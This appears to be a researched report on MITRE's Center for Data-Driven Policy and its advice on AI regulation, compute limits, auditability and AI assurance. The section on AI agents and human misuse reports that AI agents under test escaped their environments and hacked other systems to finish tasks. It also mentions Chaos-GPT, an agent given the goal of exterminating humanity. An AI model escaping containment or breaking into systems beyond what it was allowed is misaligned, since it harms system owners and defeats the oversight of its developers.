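# MITRE's Center for Data-Driven Policy and its recommendations on AI regulation and assurance

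## What the Center is and how it advises government

MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organization, set up the Center for Data-Driven Policy in September 2020 to bring the work of its engineers and scientists to the people who write laws and run federal agencies. Artificial intelligence (AI) was one of the Center's subjects from the start. MITRE can advise on AI policy but has no power to regulate. Its advice, most of it written, covers matters such as which agencies should oversee AI, how an agency can tell that a system is safe enough to use, and where federal research money should go.

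Not every MITRE recommendation comes from the Center. MITRE Labs, the organization's research arm, produced some of MITRE's best-known papers on AI.

### MITRE and the agencies that pay for it

MITRE was founded in 1958, has headquarters in McLean, Virginia, and Bedford, Massachusetts, and employs more than 9,000 people. Its main business is running federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are long-term research bodies that private organizations operate for government sponsors. The sponsor gets outside engineers who work on its problems for years and can see internal data and plans that an ordinary contractor might exploit in the next round of bidding. MITRE's *R&D Centers* page lists six FFRDCs, one fewer than MITRE had when the Center for Data-Driven Policy opened.

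| FFRDC | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and Commerce |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
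| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

MITRE presents its advice as independent and repeats the same reasons across its documents. In its March 2025 response to the White House on a national AI Action Plan, MITRE (2025) wrote that it is not allowed to lobby, does not make or sell products, has no owners or shareholders, and does not compete with industry. It concluded that its staff work under "no political or commercial pressures".

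These assurances have different bases. MITRE has no owners because it is a not-for-profit. The limits on products and competition come with its FFRDC role. MITRE writes that "by law" such centers cannot manufacture products or compete directly with industry, though it cites no statute. Its wording on lobbying has become stronger. In the 2020 founding announcement, the Center's first director said only that MITRE "doesn't lobby or take political positions". MITRE's *2024 Presidential Transition*, a web page that collects its advice to the incoming administration, describes the organization as "prohibited from lobbying", again without citing a rule.

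The claim is fairly strong on commercial interests, because MITRE has no shareholders who would gain if its analysts recommended stricter testing of AI systems and a rival's product failed. It is weaker on political interests. The government that receives the advice also pays for most of MITRE's work, and events in the spring of 2025 showed how much that matters.

Between late January and March 24 of that year, federal agencies cancelled 11 MITRE contracts. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts*, put their value at $28.5 million. That figure came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, whose published savings contained many errors. The contracts were with the National Institutes of Health, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security's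 procurement office, among others. On April 2, MITRE notified Virginia that it would lay off 442 people in McLean, between 4 and 5 percent of its workforce, by June 3.

Mark Peters, who had become chief executive the previous September, said that MITRE had already begun to move back toward its research centers and what he called "hard engineering", and that the cancellations sped this up. Some of the lost jobs were in consulting work that MITRE had drifted into. In an interview included in Nextgov/FCW's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold*, Peters said it was not MITRE's role to look like "consultants or a kind of job shop". MITRE made other cuts because it expected to lose work as federal priorities shifted.

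MITRE sent its advice on the AI Action Plan on March 13, 2025, during the contract cancellations. An organization that can lose 11 contracts in two months is under political pressure that a ban on lobbying does not remove. However, the timing does not show that anyone softened a recommendation. Finding out whether MITRE's advice changed with the administration would require comparing the texts.

MITRE also has a less obvious conflict of interest. In May 2025 MITRE (2025) answered another White House request, on the national plan for AI research, and proposed that FFRDCs and the national laboratories act as "catalysts" for large federal research challenges. In its March response, MITRE had listed FFRDCs among the possible hosts for new government computing clusters. These may well be good ideas, and MITRE knows the work, but it would also be a natural candidate to receive the funding.

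### The founding of the Center

MITRE (2020) announced the Center on September 22, 2020, promising "evidence-based, objective, nonpartisan insights" for government policymaking. Beverly Ortega Babers recounts in Upham's *Moving Forward Using Data-Driven Policies* that when she joined MITRE in 2019, vice president Jim Cook was building a team to launch the Center before the 2020 election. Babers had managed the Treasury Department's side of the 2016–17 change of administration, and she joined to help MITRE prepare for the election.

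Cook explained the Center's name in a launch-week interview with Federal News Network. He defined data-driven policy as using statistics, models, simulations and experiments to measure the effects of decisions "before they're made". The host, Tom Temin, brought up improper federal payments, which then ran to well over $100 billion a year. Cook said agencies already analyzed their data to find where fraud occurred, and the Center would go further by simulating how errors and fraud would change if, for example, an agency changed the way it tested eligibility.

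That standard is hard to meet for advice on AI. An agency that pays benefits can use years of records to model a new eligibility rule, but in 2020 nobody had comparable records of how rules for AI had worked. MITRE has therefore based much of its AI advice on engineering experience with particular systems, and much less on simulated policy outcomes of the kind Cook described.

Cook told Federal News Network that the Center would have a small dedicated staff and draw mainly on people in the FFRDCs and laboratories. It would publish papers, hold events and give research grants to universities. Some staff split their time. For example, MITRE's profile of Jared Banks, a former government official, lists him in both the Center for Strategic Competition and the Center for Data-Driven Policy, where he contributed to the presidential transition papers.

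Dave Powner was the first executive director. He had spent about 16 years as a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, and had testified to Congress more than 100 times, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *David Powner*. Duane Blackburn led science and technology policy, which includes AI. He had worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for eight years under two administrations, according to KuppingerCole's *Duane Blackburn*. Babers, who had also worked in offices the Center would advise, began as a principal strategist and later became director for domestic policy.

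The Center announced its first six papers. Powner wrote *Framework for Developing and Implementing Data Driven, Actionable, Equitable Policy*, which set out the Center's method. Others dealt with modernizing government technology, environmental change as a security problem, modeling for crises, and customer experience. The paper on AI was *Actionable Ethics for Fairness in AI*. Ethics was also the theme of the launch event. MITRE planned a panel there with Mignon Clyburn, a member of the National Security Commission on AI, and Chuck Howell, a MITRE specialist who supported the commission's work.

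### Requests for information and transition memos

The Center has given most of its advice on AI in responses to requests for information (RFIs), which are public calls by federal agencies for written advice before they set policy. Anyone may respond, including companies, universities, advocacy groups, and private citizens. The agency need not follow any of the advice.

MITRE was answering requests for information on AI before the Center existed. In June 2019 it responded to NIST on AI standards, with Blackburn, then a policy analyst, as the contact (MITRE, 2019). After 2020 he did the same work under the Center's name, including a July 2023 response advising OSTP on a national AI strategy (MITRE, 2023). For the 2025 AI Action Plan, MITRE says the Center "led a cross-MITRE analysis" of OSTP's questions. The Center coordinated the responses while specialists elsewhere in MITRE supplied much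 of the content, so a document that lists the Center as its contact can reflect the views of engineers who never worked there.

The cover of the 2025 responses permits the government to reuse their contents "without attribution", so officials could copy a paragraph into a federal plan without crediting MITRE. This makes MITRE's influence hard to judge. If a later policy resembles a MITRE recommendation, officials may have copied it, heard the same idea from many respondents, or settled on it already.

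Before a presidential election, MITRE writes short transition memos for whoever wins and offers them to both parties. MITRE says the 2024 recipients were the parties' transition teams, the White House, the federal transition coordinator at the General Services Administration, and a network of nonpartisan "good government" groups. The subjects that year included AI, cyber defense, transportation, space, supply chains and the use of radio spectrum. The memos are a better guide to MITRE's own priorities than its RFI responses, because MITRE chooses what to raise in them instead of answering questions set in advance.

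### Work with Congress and the ban on lobbying

MITRE's clearest link to congressional action on AI predates the Center. In 2020 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, worked with Representatives Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, on a series of white papers that led to a congressional resolution on AI. A resolution of this kind states a position but does not make law. Powner told Federal News Network that MITRE had taken part in the expert panel behind the effort, but he did not say which passages, if any, came from MITRE.

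Testimony is easier to attribute, but the documented cases concern cybersecurity. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, testified at a House Homeland Security hearing on the water sector on February 6, 2024, and warned of Chinese preparations to attack American infrastructure (MITRE, 2024). On July 25 he testified before a House Oversight subcommittee about conflicting cybersecurity rules. No comparable record has surfaced of a MITRE witness asking Congress for a specific AI measure, or of an AI bill that MITRE helped draft.

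The July hearing is a good example of how MITRE advises. *Testimony of Dr. Charles Clancy* (2024) asks that NIST catalog the differences between existing security standards, that regulators accept one another's audits where requirements overlap, and that the government create a single clearinghouse for reports of cyberattacks. As an example, Clancy described a Chinese state hacking group's attack on MITRE earlier that year. MITRE then had to report to more than ten federal agencies, on different deadlines, when it could tell many of them only "maybe". He cited a MITRE transition paper on the clearinghouse and MITRE's response to a request for information from the National Cyber Director on the wider problem, so the same body of advice had gone to a transition team, an executive office and a congressional committee.

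Clancy also objected to making NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework a condition of federal contracts. He argued that the framework provides no way to measure compliance, so a contractor's promise to comply would be meaningless. The same objection applies to any voluntary framework that a legislature might want to make binding, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

MITRE may not lobby but has a government relations team, partly because lobbying has a narrower meaning in federal law than in ordinary speech. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 excludes from its definition of a lobbying contact both testimony to a congressional committee and comments that an agency has invited by public notice, such as RFI responses. MITRE's own statements of the ban do not define lobbying, but they are consistent with allowing staff to explain, brief and answer questions but not to campaign for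 a bill.

MITRE is in frequent contact with members of Congress and their staff. Senator Mark Warner and Representatives Donald Beyer and Gerry Connolly joined MITRE for the March 2024 opening of its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which looks for risks in AI systems before agencies adopt them. MITRE's *March 2026* newsletter reported visits by Representatives Don Bacon and James Walkinshaw, and quoted Walkinshaw calling MITRE "an exceptional and essential national asset". Its *August 2026* newsletter mentioned a session MITRE had hosted for the Congressional Staff Association on AI.

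None of this requires asking for a vote, but it does build goodwill among people who decide federal budgets, and informing them can come close to persuading them. In his July 2024 testimony, Clancy said that a pending Senate bill on harmonizing cyber rules "involves years of pilots", and he closed by urging the committee to "move from study to action". Such statements are lawful in invited testimony, but they are also advocacy in the everyday sense of the word.

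### Whether the Center still operates

The Center was certainly active on March 13, 2025, when MITRE's response on the AI Action Plan listed Blackburn and the Center as its contact. On May 29, *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* instead gave a government relations address, with Katie Enos and Michael Garris as contacts. It lists five authors, including Garris, Robbins and Clancy but not Blackburn. A change of contact on one document is weak evidence that the Center is no longer active, but most later signs also suggest this.

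By February 2026 the web address of the Center's home page led to MITRE's *Policy and Thought Leadership* page, which offers much the same nonpartisan, evidence-based advice but does not mention the Center. By September the Center's former publications page had the same heading. In April MITRE (2026) named Sara Prentice vice president of communications and external affairs, with duties that include "engagement with policymakers." The newsletters for February through May, July and August 2026 do not name the Center either. The August issue gives the government relations address for readers who want to learn more.

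MITRE's September 2026 list of executives has no entry for the Center either, but this is weak evidence because the list covers only vice presidents and above. Powner, as executive director, would probably not have appeared on it even in the Center's busiest years.

Some records suggest otherwise. MITRE's staff page *Beverly Ortega Babers*, still online in April 2026, listed her as director of domestic policy at the Center. Powner's profile at the National Academy of Public Administration lists him as acting managing director for congressional relations at GAO from 2025, but also marks his post at the Center as "Present". He is unlikely to hold both jobs, so the Center entry is probably out of date, and Babers's page may be too.

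The available sources do not show whether the Center still operates. MITRE does not appear to have announced a closure, and reports on the 2025 layoffs do not link them to the Center. The most likely explanation is that MITRE stopped using the name between March 2025 and February 2026 and moved the work to its government relations and communications staff, while technical specialists such as Garris and Clancy kept writing the advice on AI.

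## Who should regulate AI, and what should be regulated

*A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (June 2023), MITRE's fullest proposal for regulating AI, mainly advises leaving regulation to the agencies that already oversee particular industries. It came out a month after congressional hearings on AI. Four of the five people who wrote it worked at MITRE Labs: Charles Clancy (then its head), Douglas Robbins, Ozgur Eris and Lashon Booker. The fifth, Katie Enos, was on MITRE's government relations team. The paper did not come from the Center, though Duane Blackburn of the Center was one of its reviewers.

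Clancy and colleagues gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulates some medical software as a device in its own right. They wanted the FDA to extend those rules to healthcare software that uses AI, so that Congress would not need to create a new AI agency to review the same products. The FDA would have to hire more people who understand AI, but its staff already know medicine.

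### Three uses of AI and a remedy for each

Clancy and colleagues took their method from security engineering, where a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, a threat is anything that exploits the weakness (on purpose or by accident), and the risk is the harm that could follow. They sorted AI into three categories and chose a different focus for regulation in each.

When AI is a component of a larger system, such as face recognition in photo software, attackers can corrupt its training data or feed it inputs designed to fool it. The paper recommends reducing these vulnerabilities through each industry's own rules. Seven of its thirteen recommendations cover AI used as a component. AI components should meet ordinary software standards as well as AI-specific ones. Regulated industries should plan how to apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, or find another method if they think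 it inadequate. Rules should cover how components interact, because complex software fails more often through bad interactions than through one broken part. Before deployment, developers should write an assurance case, a documented argument that the system has certain properties in a stated setting. Under the other three of the seven, regulators should use existing industry rules first, keep reviewing individual uses as the technology changes, and promote trusted ways of sharing information.

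AI can augment criminals as well as legitimate users. A language model, for example, can help someone write phishing emails or find flaws in a computer network. MITRE thought limiting this kind of help was neither feasible nor desirable, since AI can also help a pathologist find cancer cells. It preferred to deter misuse through punishment. It recommended that AI systems keep records that let investigators establish who used them, how and for what, which MITRE calls system auditability. It also recommended that penalties rise with the harm done, and that the law distinguish deliberate misuse from accidents. Finally, it recommended that outside watchdogs or the public be able to monitor AI applications in close to real time, because prosecution comes too late to stop a disinformation campaign before an election.

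The last category is AI with agency, or AI that pursues goals by itself. The paper's example was Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out over the internet. Someone had given a version called Chaos-GPT the goal of exterminating humanity. Clancy and colleagues pointed out that such a program has to exploit the same vulnerabilities as a human hacker, so they recommended strengthening federal plans for critical infrastructure and considering automated attacks to test its defenses. They also wanted federal money for a common vocabulary and framework in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They said the law should distinguish responsible research from malicious use but hold both accountable for harm.

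These categories describe uses of AI, and a single model can fall into all three. A hospital can build a language model into its software while a fraudster uses the same model to write emails and a hobbyist turns it into an agent. Under MITRE's plan, regulators would examine the hospital's product before deployment, and police would pursue the fraudster afterwards. The plan doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for examining the model before release.

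### Audits, licenses and light rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted to regulate the model itself. Its policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), followed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in the largest AI experiments. The brief's main complaint about American policy was that a company could deploy a powerful system without any independent assessment. NIST's framework did not solve this, in the institute's view, because it let organizations "accept" risks they created for everyone else.

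The institute proposed that accredited outside auditors certify high-risk and general-purpose systems before deployment. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment to access large amounts of computing power, and national AI agencies would set thresholds, require impact assessments and enforce the results. Developers of general-purpose systems would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) added licensing for the most powerful systems, under which developers would carry "the burden of proving suitability for deployment".

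MITRE and the institute agreed that someone should check AI before people rely on it. But an assurance case is the developer's own argument, whereas the institute wanted an outsider to be able to refuse certification. They also disagreed about liability. MITRE wanted to penalize mainly people who misuse AI, but also to hold researchers accountable for harm they cause unintentionally.

Licensing had support from industry and from both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain level of capability, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent licensing body. To hold a license,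 companies would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents, according to Blumenthal's office. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would keep its staff from growing too close to industry. The senators' 2025 bill would bar developers from deploying advanced models commercially until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

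Others think the greater danger is too much regulation. In its March 2026 legislative framework, quoted by PYMNTS, the White House told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also asked for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under relaxed rules, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank, accepts "sensible safeguards" in its November 2026 commentary *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, but argues that development pauses and expansive rules would hold back American companies and deprive the public of some of AI's benefits. On this view, government should also help hospitals, schools and factories adopt AI.

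MITRE's 2023 paper is close to the White House position on who should regulate AI, but it recommends that regulators do more, including using assurance cases before deployment. Supporters of light-touch regulation would probably see this as a burden.

### Limits on computing power

Clancy and colleagues rejected computing power as a "regulatory throttle" because researchers were already finding ways to do more with less computing, and because a limit that only some countries enforced could give America's adversaries an advantage. They added that countries serious about a treaty would have to be ready to use military force against those that broke it.

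This last point went well beyond the institute's proposal, which asked governments to monitor data centers in their own jurisdictions and make access conditional on a risk assessment. MITRE also gave little evidence on efficiency. It cited a 2021 paper on LoRA, a technique that makes it much cheaper to adapt an existing model to a new task but does not make it cheap to train a leading model from scratch.

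California, New York and Illinois now define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. These laws use computing power to decide who has extra duties, and they do not limit how much of it developers can use. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

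Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. So the state thresholds can miss some of the most capable models.

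MITRE was therefore right about fixed thresholds, but computing power can still have a role in regulation. The institute had expected algorithms to improve, but argued that the most powerful systems would still be too expensive for all but the richest developers. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A regulator could use it to decide which companies to watch, and then test their models directly.

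The evidence on partial enforcement is mixed. Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export many advanced chips to certain destinations. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute noted that Chinese companies were getting around the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since developed frontier models. This shows that the controls have gaps, but not how advanced those firms would be without them. Export controls also differ from the limits MITRE had in mind, because they restrict a rival's computing power but not what American developers can train.

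Some advocates would solve the problem by making the limits global. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power worldwide. MITRE's objection that a global system would be extremely hard to set up applies fully to this proposal. Controls also have to act early. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, so export controls can help only at the right chokepoints.

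### AI agents and human misuse

The 2023 paper called the danger from people misusing AI "much more tangible and plausible in the near term" than the danger of AI developing hostile aims. Clancy and colleagues also opposed any limit on progress toward artificial general intelligence, because they thought such limits would block useful advances and nobody could enforce them worldwide.

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. These incidents do not fit either side of MITRE's comparison. The agents were being tested, not used by criminals, and an agent without hostile aims may still break into a computer because doing so helps it finish a task.

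MITRE's ranking could still be correct if criminals using AI do more damage overall, but these disclosures don't show whether they do. The paper's practical advice also looks sensible. Better-defended infrastructure helps against any intruder, and the paper called for "safe environments with regulated guidelines" for research on agents, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. But it said little about who would write or enforce those guidelines. This question is now practical in Europe, where some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act, as The Next Web reported in October 2026.

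The incidents also show a weakness in MITRE's view of agency. The paper treats purpose as an "inherently human quality" that AI either receives as an instruction or infers from human behavior. That may be true, but an agent given a harmless purpose can still choose a harmful method, and punishing bad intentions does not help much in those cases.

### Auditability and the 2024 transition memo

If the government does not restrict general-purpose models before release, MITRE's approach depends heavily on catching people who misuse them, and prosecuting those people requires evidence. MITRE wanted AI systems to document both a user's harmful intent and the actions that followed. It did not specify which records companies should keep, for how long, or who could read them. It admitted that some users might still remain anonymous.

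Auditing works best when a company runs the model on its own servers and can log each request. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately and keep no log. MITRE saw open-source AI as good for smaller companies but did not explain how its auditing rule would apply to it. For agents, a log of the user's request would also not be enough, because investigators would need to know what the agent did next.

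*Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation*, the Center's July 2024 transition memo, addresses auditability. It makes nine recommendations, several adapted from the 2023 paper.

| Recommendation in the 2024 memo | Relation to the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Connect White House policymakers with the agencies that carry out AI policy | New |
| Require assurance for each sector, through a four-step process and an AI Assurance Plan | Develops the call for assurance before deployment |
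| Support the AI-ISAC, a center for sharing reports of AI incidents | Develops the call for information sharing |
| Monitor how adversaries use AI, and keep testing American AI systems for weaknesses | New |
| Mandate auditability by executive order, and make developers disclose training data and underlying models | Auditability is old; the order and the disclosures are new |
| Promote alignment research, and refine the law on AI with agency | Mostly the same |
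| Strengthen infrastructure plans, and create a task force to propose regulatory updates | Mostly the same; the task force is new |
| Let agencies adapt AI governance to their needs, above minimum standards | New |
| Create a National AI Center of Excellence | New |

In the memo, MITRE asked the new president to issue the auditability order within six months. An executive order directs federal agencies, so making private developers disclose their training data would require some other legal authority, which MITRE did not name. Agencies could have written the requirement into their contracts, but that would have covered only companies that sell to the government.

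The National AI Center of Excellence would share lessons among sector regulators, improve assurance methods and conduct its own research. The memo gives it no licensing power but concedes that sector regulators need somewhere to pool what they learn. MITRE suggested supporting this work with a network of laboratories modeled on its own AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, so it was again well placed to benefit from its advice.

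President Trump's main order on the security of advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, came in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, does not require audit trails or disclosure of training data, but it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order thus includes the punishment half of MITRE's plan but omits the records meant to support it.

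### One regulator or many

The FDA example suits MITRE's argument because a medical product has a known use and a regulator with long experience of it. A general-purpose model can both advise a patient and look for security flaws in a bank's network. If each regulator tested the model separately, they would repeat much of the same work, even though MITRE favored its approach partly because it would be "less duplicative". Many uses also fall outside any regulated industry.

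The institute proposed a national agency that would gather expertise in one place and avoid inconsistent rules. But a new agency would know less about medicine than the FDA and less about aircraft than the Federal Aviation Administration, and it might delay low-risk products in both fields. A reasonable compromise would leave finished products with sector regulators and make one body responsible for the most capable models.

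In 2026, the federal government moved toward central review of AI without creating a new agency. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Under an order issued on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that its section on these models does not authorize mandatory licensing.

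Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. Adam Conner recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, and calls the program "voluntary" in name only. His later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers because it is unpublished.

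Conner's think tank often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as involuntary licensing, so the view is not only partisan. The order's disclaimer does not prevent such licensing because it covers only the section on frontier models and does not limit other legal powers, such as export controls.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious. It says the order stops short of licensing and warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that participating companies may face questions about their training data. Answering them would be private disclosure, unlike the public transparency that MITRE's memo linked to public trust.

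The government partly followed MITRE's advice by relying on existing agencies and their existing powers. But these were security agencies reviewing general-purpose models before release, a job the 2023 paper had not assigned to anyone. The episode is good evidence that the sector-by-sector plan had a gap, but not that filling it requires a new agency. It counts against secret review, because a developer cannot write a convincing assurance case for standards it has not seen. The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could approve one company's model and block a rival's for political or financial reasons. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for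 AI model release*).

### What the polls show about demand for regulation

MITRE has also used public opinion to support regulation. It commissioned two online surveys of American adults from the Harris Poll, both weighted to be representative. The first questioned 2,050 people on November 3–7, 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and MITRE (2023) published the results in February. The second questioned 2,063 people on July 13–17, 2023, and MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports the results.

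| Share who agreed | November 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI technologies are safe and secure | 48% | 39% |
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70% | 81% |
| AI is ready for critical uses in defense and national security | 54% | 46% |
| AI should be regulated | 82% | 78% to 90%, depending on generation |

The 2022 statement on regulation was "I believe AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". The 82 percent includes people who agreed strongly and people who agreed somewhat, and one of MITRE's slides gives 81 percent. In a separate survey of 200 technology experts, 91 percent agreed. For 2023, MITRE's announcement gives support only by generation, from 78 percent of Generation Z to 90 percent of baby boomers. One paragraph of MITRE's *AI Trends* web page mistakenly gives the 2023 result for "safe and secure", 39 percent, as the 2022 figure.

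The poll question is easy to agree with because it mentions a benefit, consumer protection, but no drawback, such as higher prices or slower access to new products. It also leaves out who would regulate and how, so someone who wanted the FDA to update its software rules could agree, and so could someone who wanted to license every large model. The polls are good evidence that most Americans in 2022 and 2023 liked the idea of regulating AI, but not that they preferred MITRE's version. More specifically, MITRE found in the second poll that more than 75 percent of respondents were concerned that people using AI might not be held accountable for their actions, which gives some support to auditability.

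In a more recent survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, majorities across party lines said that the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. This is better evidence of demand for new rules, because people were judging the rules they already had.

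## AI assurance and the sharing of incidents

Most Americans polled by MITRE in July 2023 wanted industry to invest more in AI assurance. A month earlier, MITRE had answered questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying accountability for AI. MITRE's response, which listed the Center as its contact, defined AI assurance as a process throughout a system's life that gives "justified confidence" that the system will work effectively at acceptable risk (MITRE, 2023).

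The idea of justified confidence comes from an international software standard, under which people need stronger evidence the more they depend on a system. A hospital therefore needs more evidence for software that suggests treatments than for software that schedules cleaners.

A year later, Robbins, Eris and three other engineers and scientists at MITRE Labs turned the idea into a procedure. Their paper, *AI Assurance* (2024), defined assurance as "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life so that the system benefits the people it affects. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (MITRE, 2025) keeps this wording. The newer definition describes the work of assurance and no longer includes confidence as the result. Robbins and colleagues accept that some people may still find the remaining risk too high.

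### Four steps and an Assurance Plan

The first step is to discover assurance needs. A team studies the problem, the proposed system, its surroundings, the ways people might misuse it, and what went wrong with similar systems. It then characterizes and prioritizes the risks, mostly by expert judgment of how severe and how likely each one is. The intended use matters a great deal. Developers may understand the general risks of a language model but know little about what happens when an agency uses it to sort benefit claims.

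In the third step, the team evaluates the risks by testing the software, the whole system, the system with its users, and finally the system in working conditions. Early in development, a paper prototype may be enough. In the last step, the team manages the risks, for example by changing the design, limiting who can use the system or training its operators. It then tests again and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

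Much of this comes from existing risk management standards, including NIST's. Robbins and colleagues add to them by counting poor performance as an assurance problem even when nobody gets hurt, and by putting more weight on discovery, because engineers understand the risks of AI less well than those of machinery.

The team records its work in an AI Assurance Plan, which has 13 parts in three groups.

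| Group | What the team records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Process management (4 parts) | Activities, resources and deadlines, responsible people, and the organization's AI policies | First step |
| System characterization (3 parts) | Intended use, testable requirements, and an assessment of the risks | First three steps, with updates in the fourth |
| Life cycle assurance (6 parts) | Rules for documentation, software versions, changes, reported problems, monitoring and testing | Fourth step |

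The plan stays in use after deployment. If the developer replaces the underlying model, for instance, the rules for changes should specify whether staff need to repeat the assurance process.

An Assurance Plan has a different purpose from a model card, which is a short description that a developer publishes with a model, usually covering its intended uses, training data and test scores. An assurance case differs from both because it argues for a claim about one system in one setting. For example, a developer might claim that a hospital robot will not put one patient's readings in another patient's record, then present the evidence and explain why it supports the claim. Critics can challenge a particular step in that argument, which is hard to do with a list of test scores.

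In its 2023 regulation paper, MITRE asked for assurance cases before deployment, but none of the 13 parts of the plan is explicitly an assurance case. The plan contains most of the material for one, plus instructions for maintenance, but does not require a written argument connecting the evidence to a claim. Ariel Kapusta, who helped write the 2024 paper, later worked with two officials from the Defense Department's AI office on an approach that does start from claims, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025).

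### A hospital robot as an example

MITRE tried the process on a prototype hospital robot. A clinician sends the robot to a patient, and it finds the room, measures the patient's vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

The team began the plan while engineers were still building the robot. It found needs that an ordinary safety review might miss. For example, patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so wasting their time counted as a problem. When the team ranked the risks, two hazards stood out. The robot might misidentify a patient, which could lead to the wrong treatment. It might also delay care by getting lost, which the team expected to happen fairly often.

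Tests supported these judgments, and the engineers changed the design. They arranged the software so that several unlikely failures would have to coincide before the robot identified the wrong patient. They also added a system similar to indoor GPS to check the robot's location. Because the new parts could fail too, the team repeated the process and this time listed 58 risks. After tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, it judged the risks adequately controlled but found some components that engineers could still improve.

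Robbins and colleagues give no pass marks for these tests, so the numbers here and in the next paragraph are hypothetical. Suppose the hospital will accept readings going into the wrong record on at most 1 visit in 10,000, and the robot getting lost without detecting it on at most 1 trip in 1,000. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So they would need about 30,000 correct identifications in a row to meet the first threshold and 3,000 successful trips in a row to meet the second. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 trips would take 1,000 hours. Much of the testing would have to happen in simulation, and the reliability of the results would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

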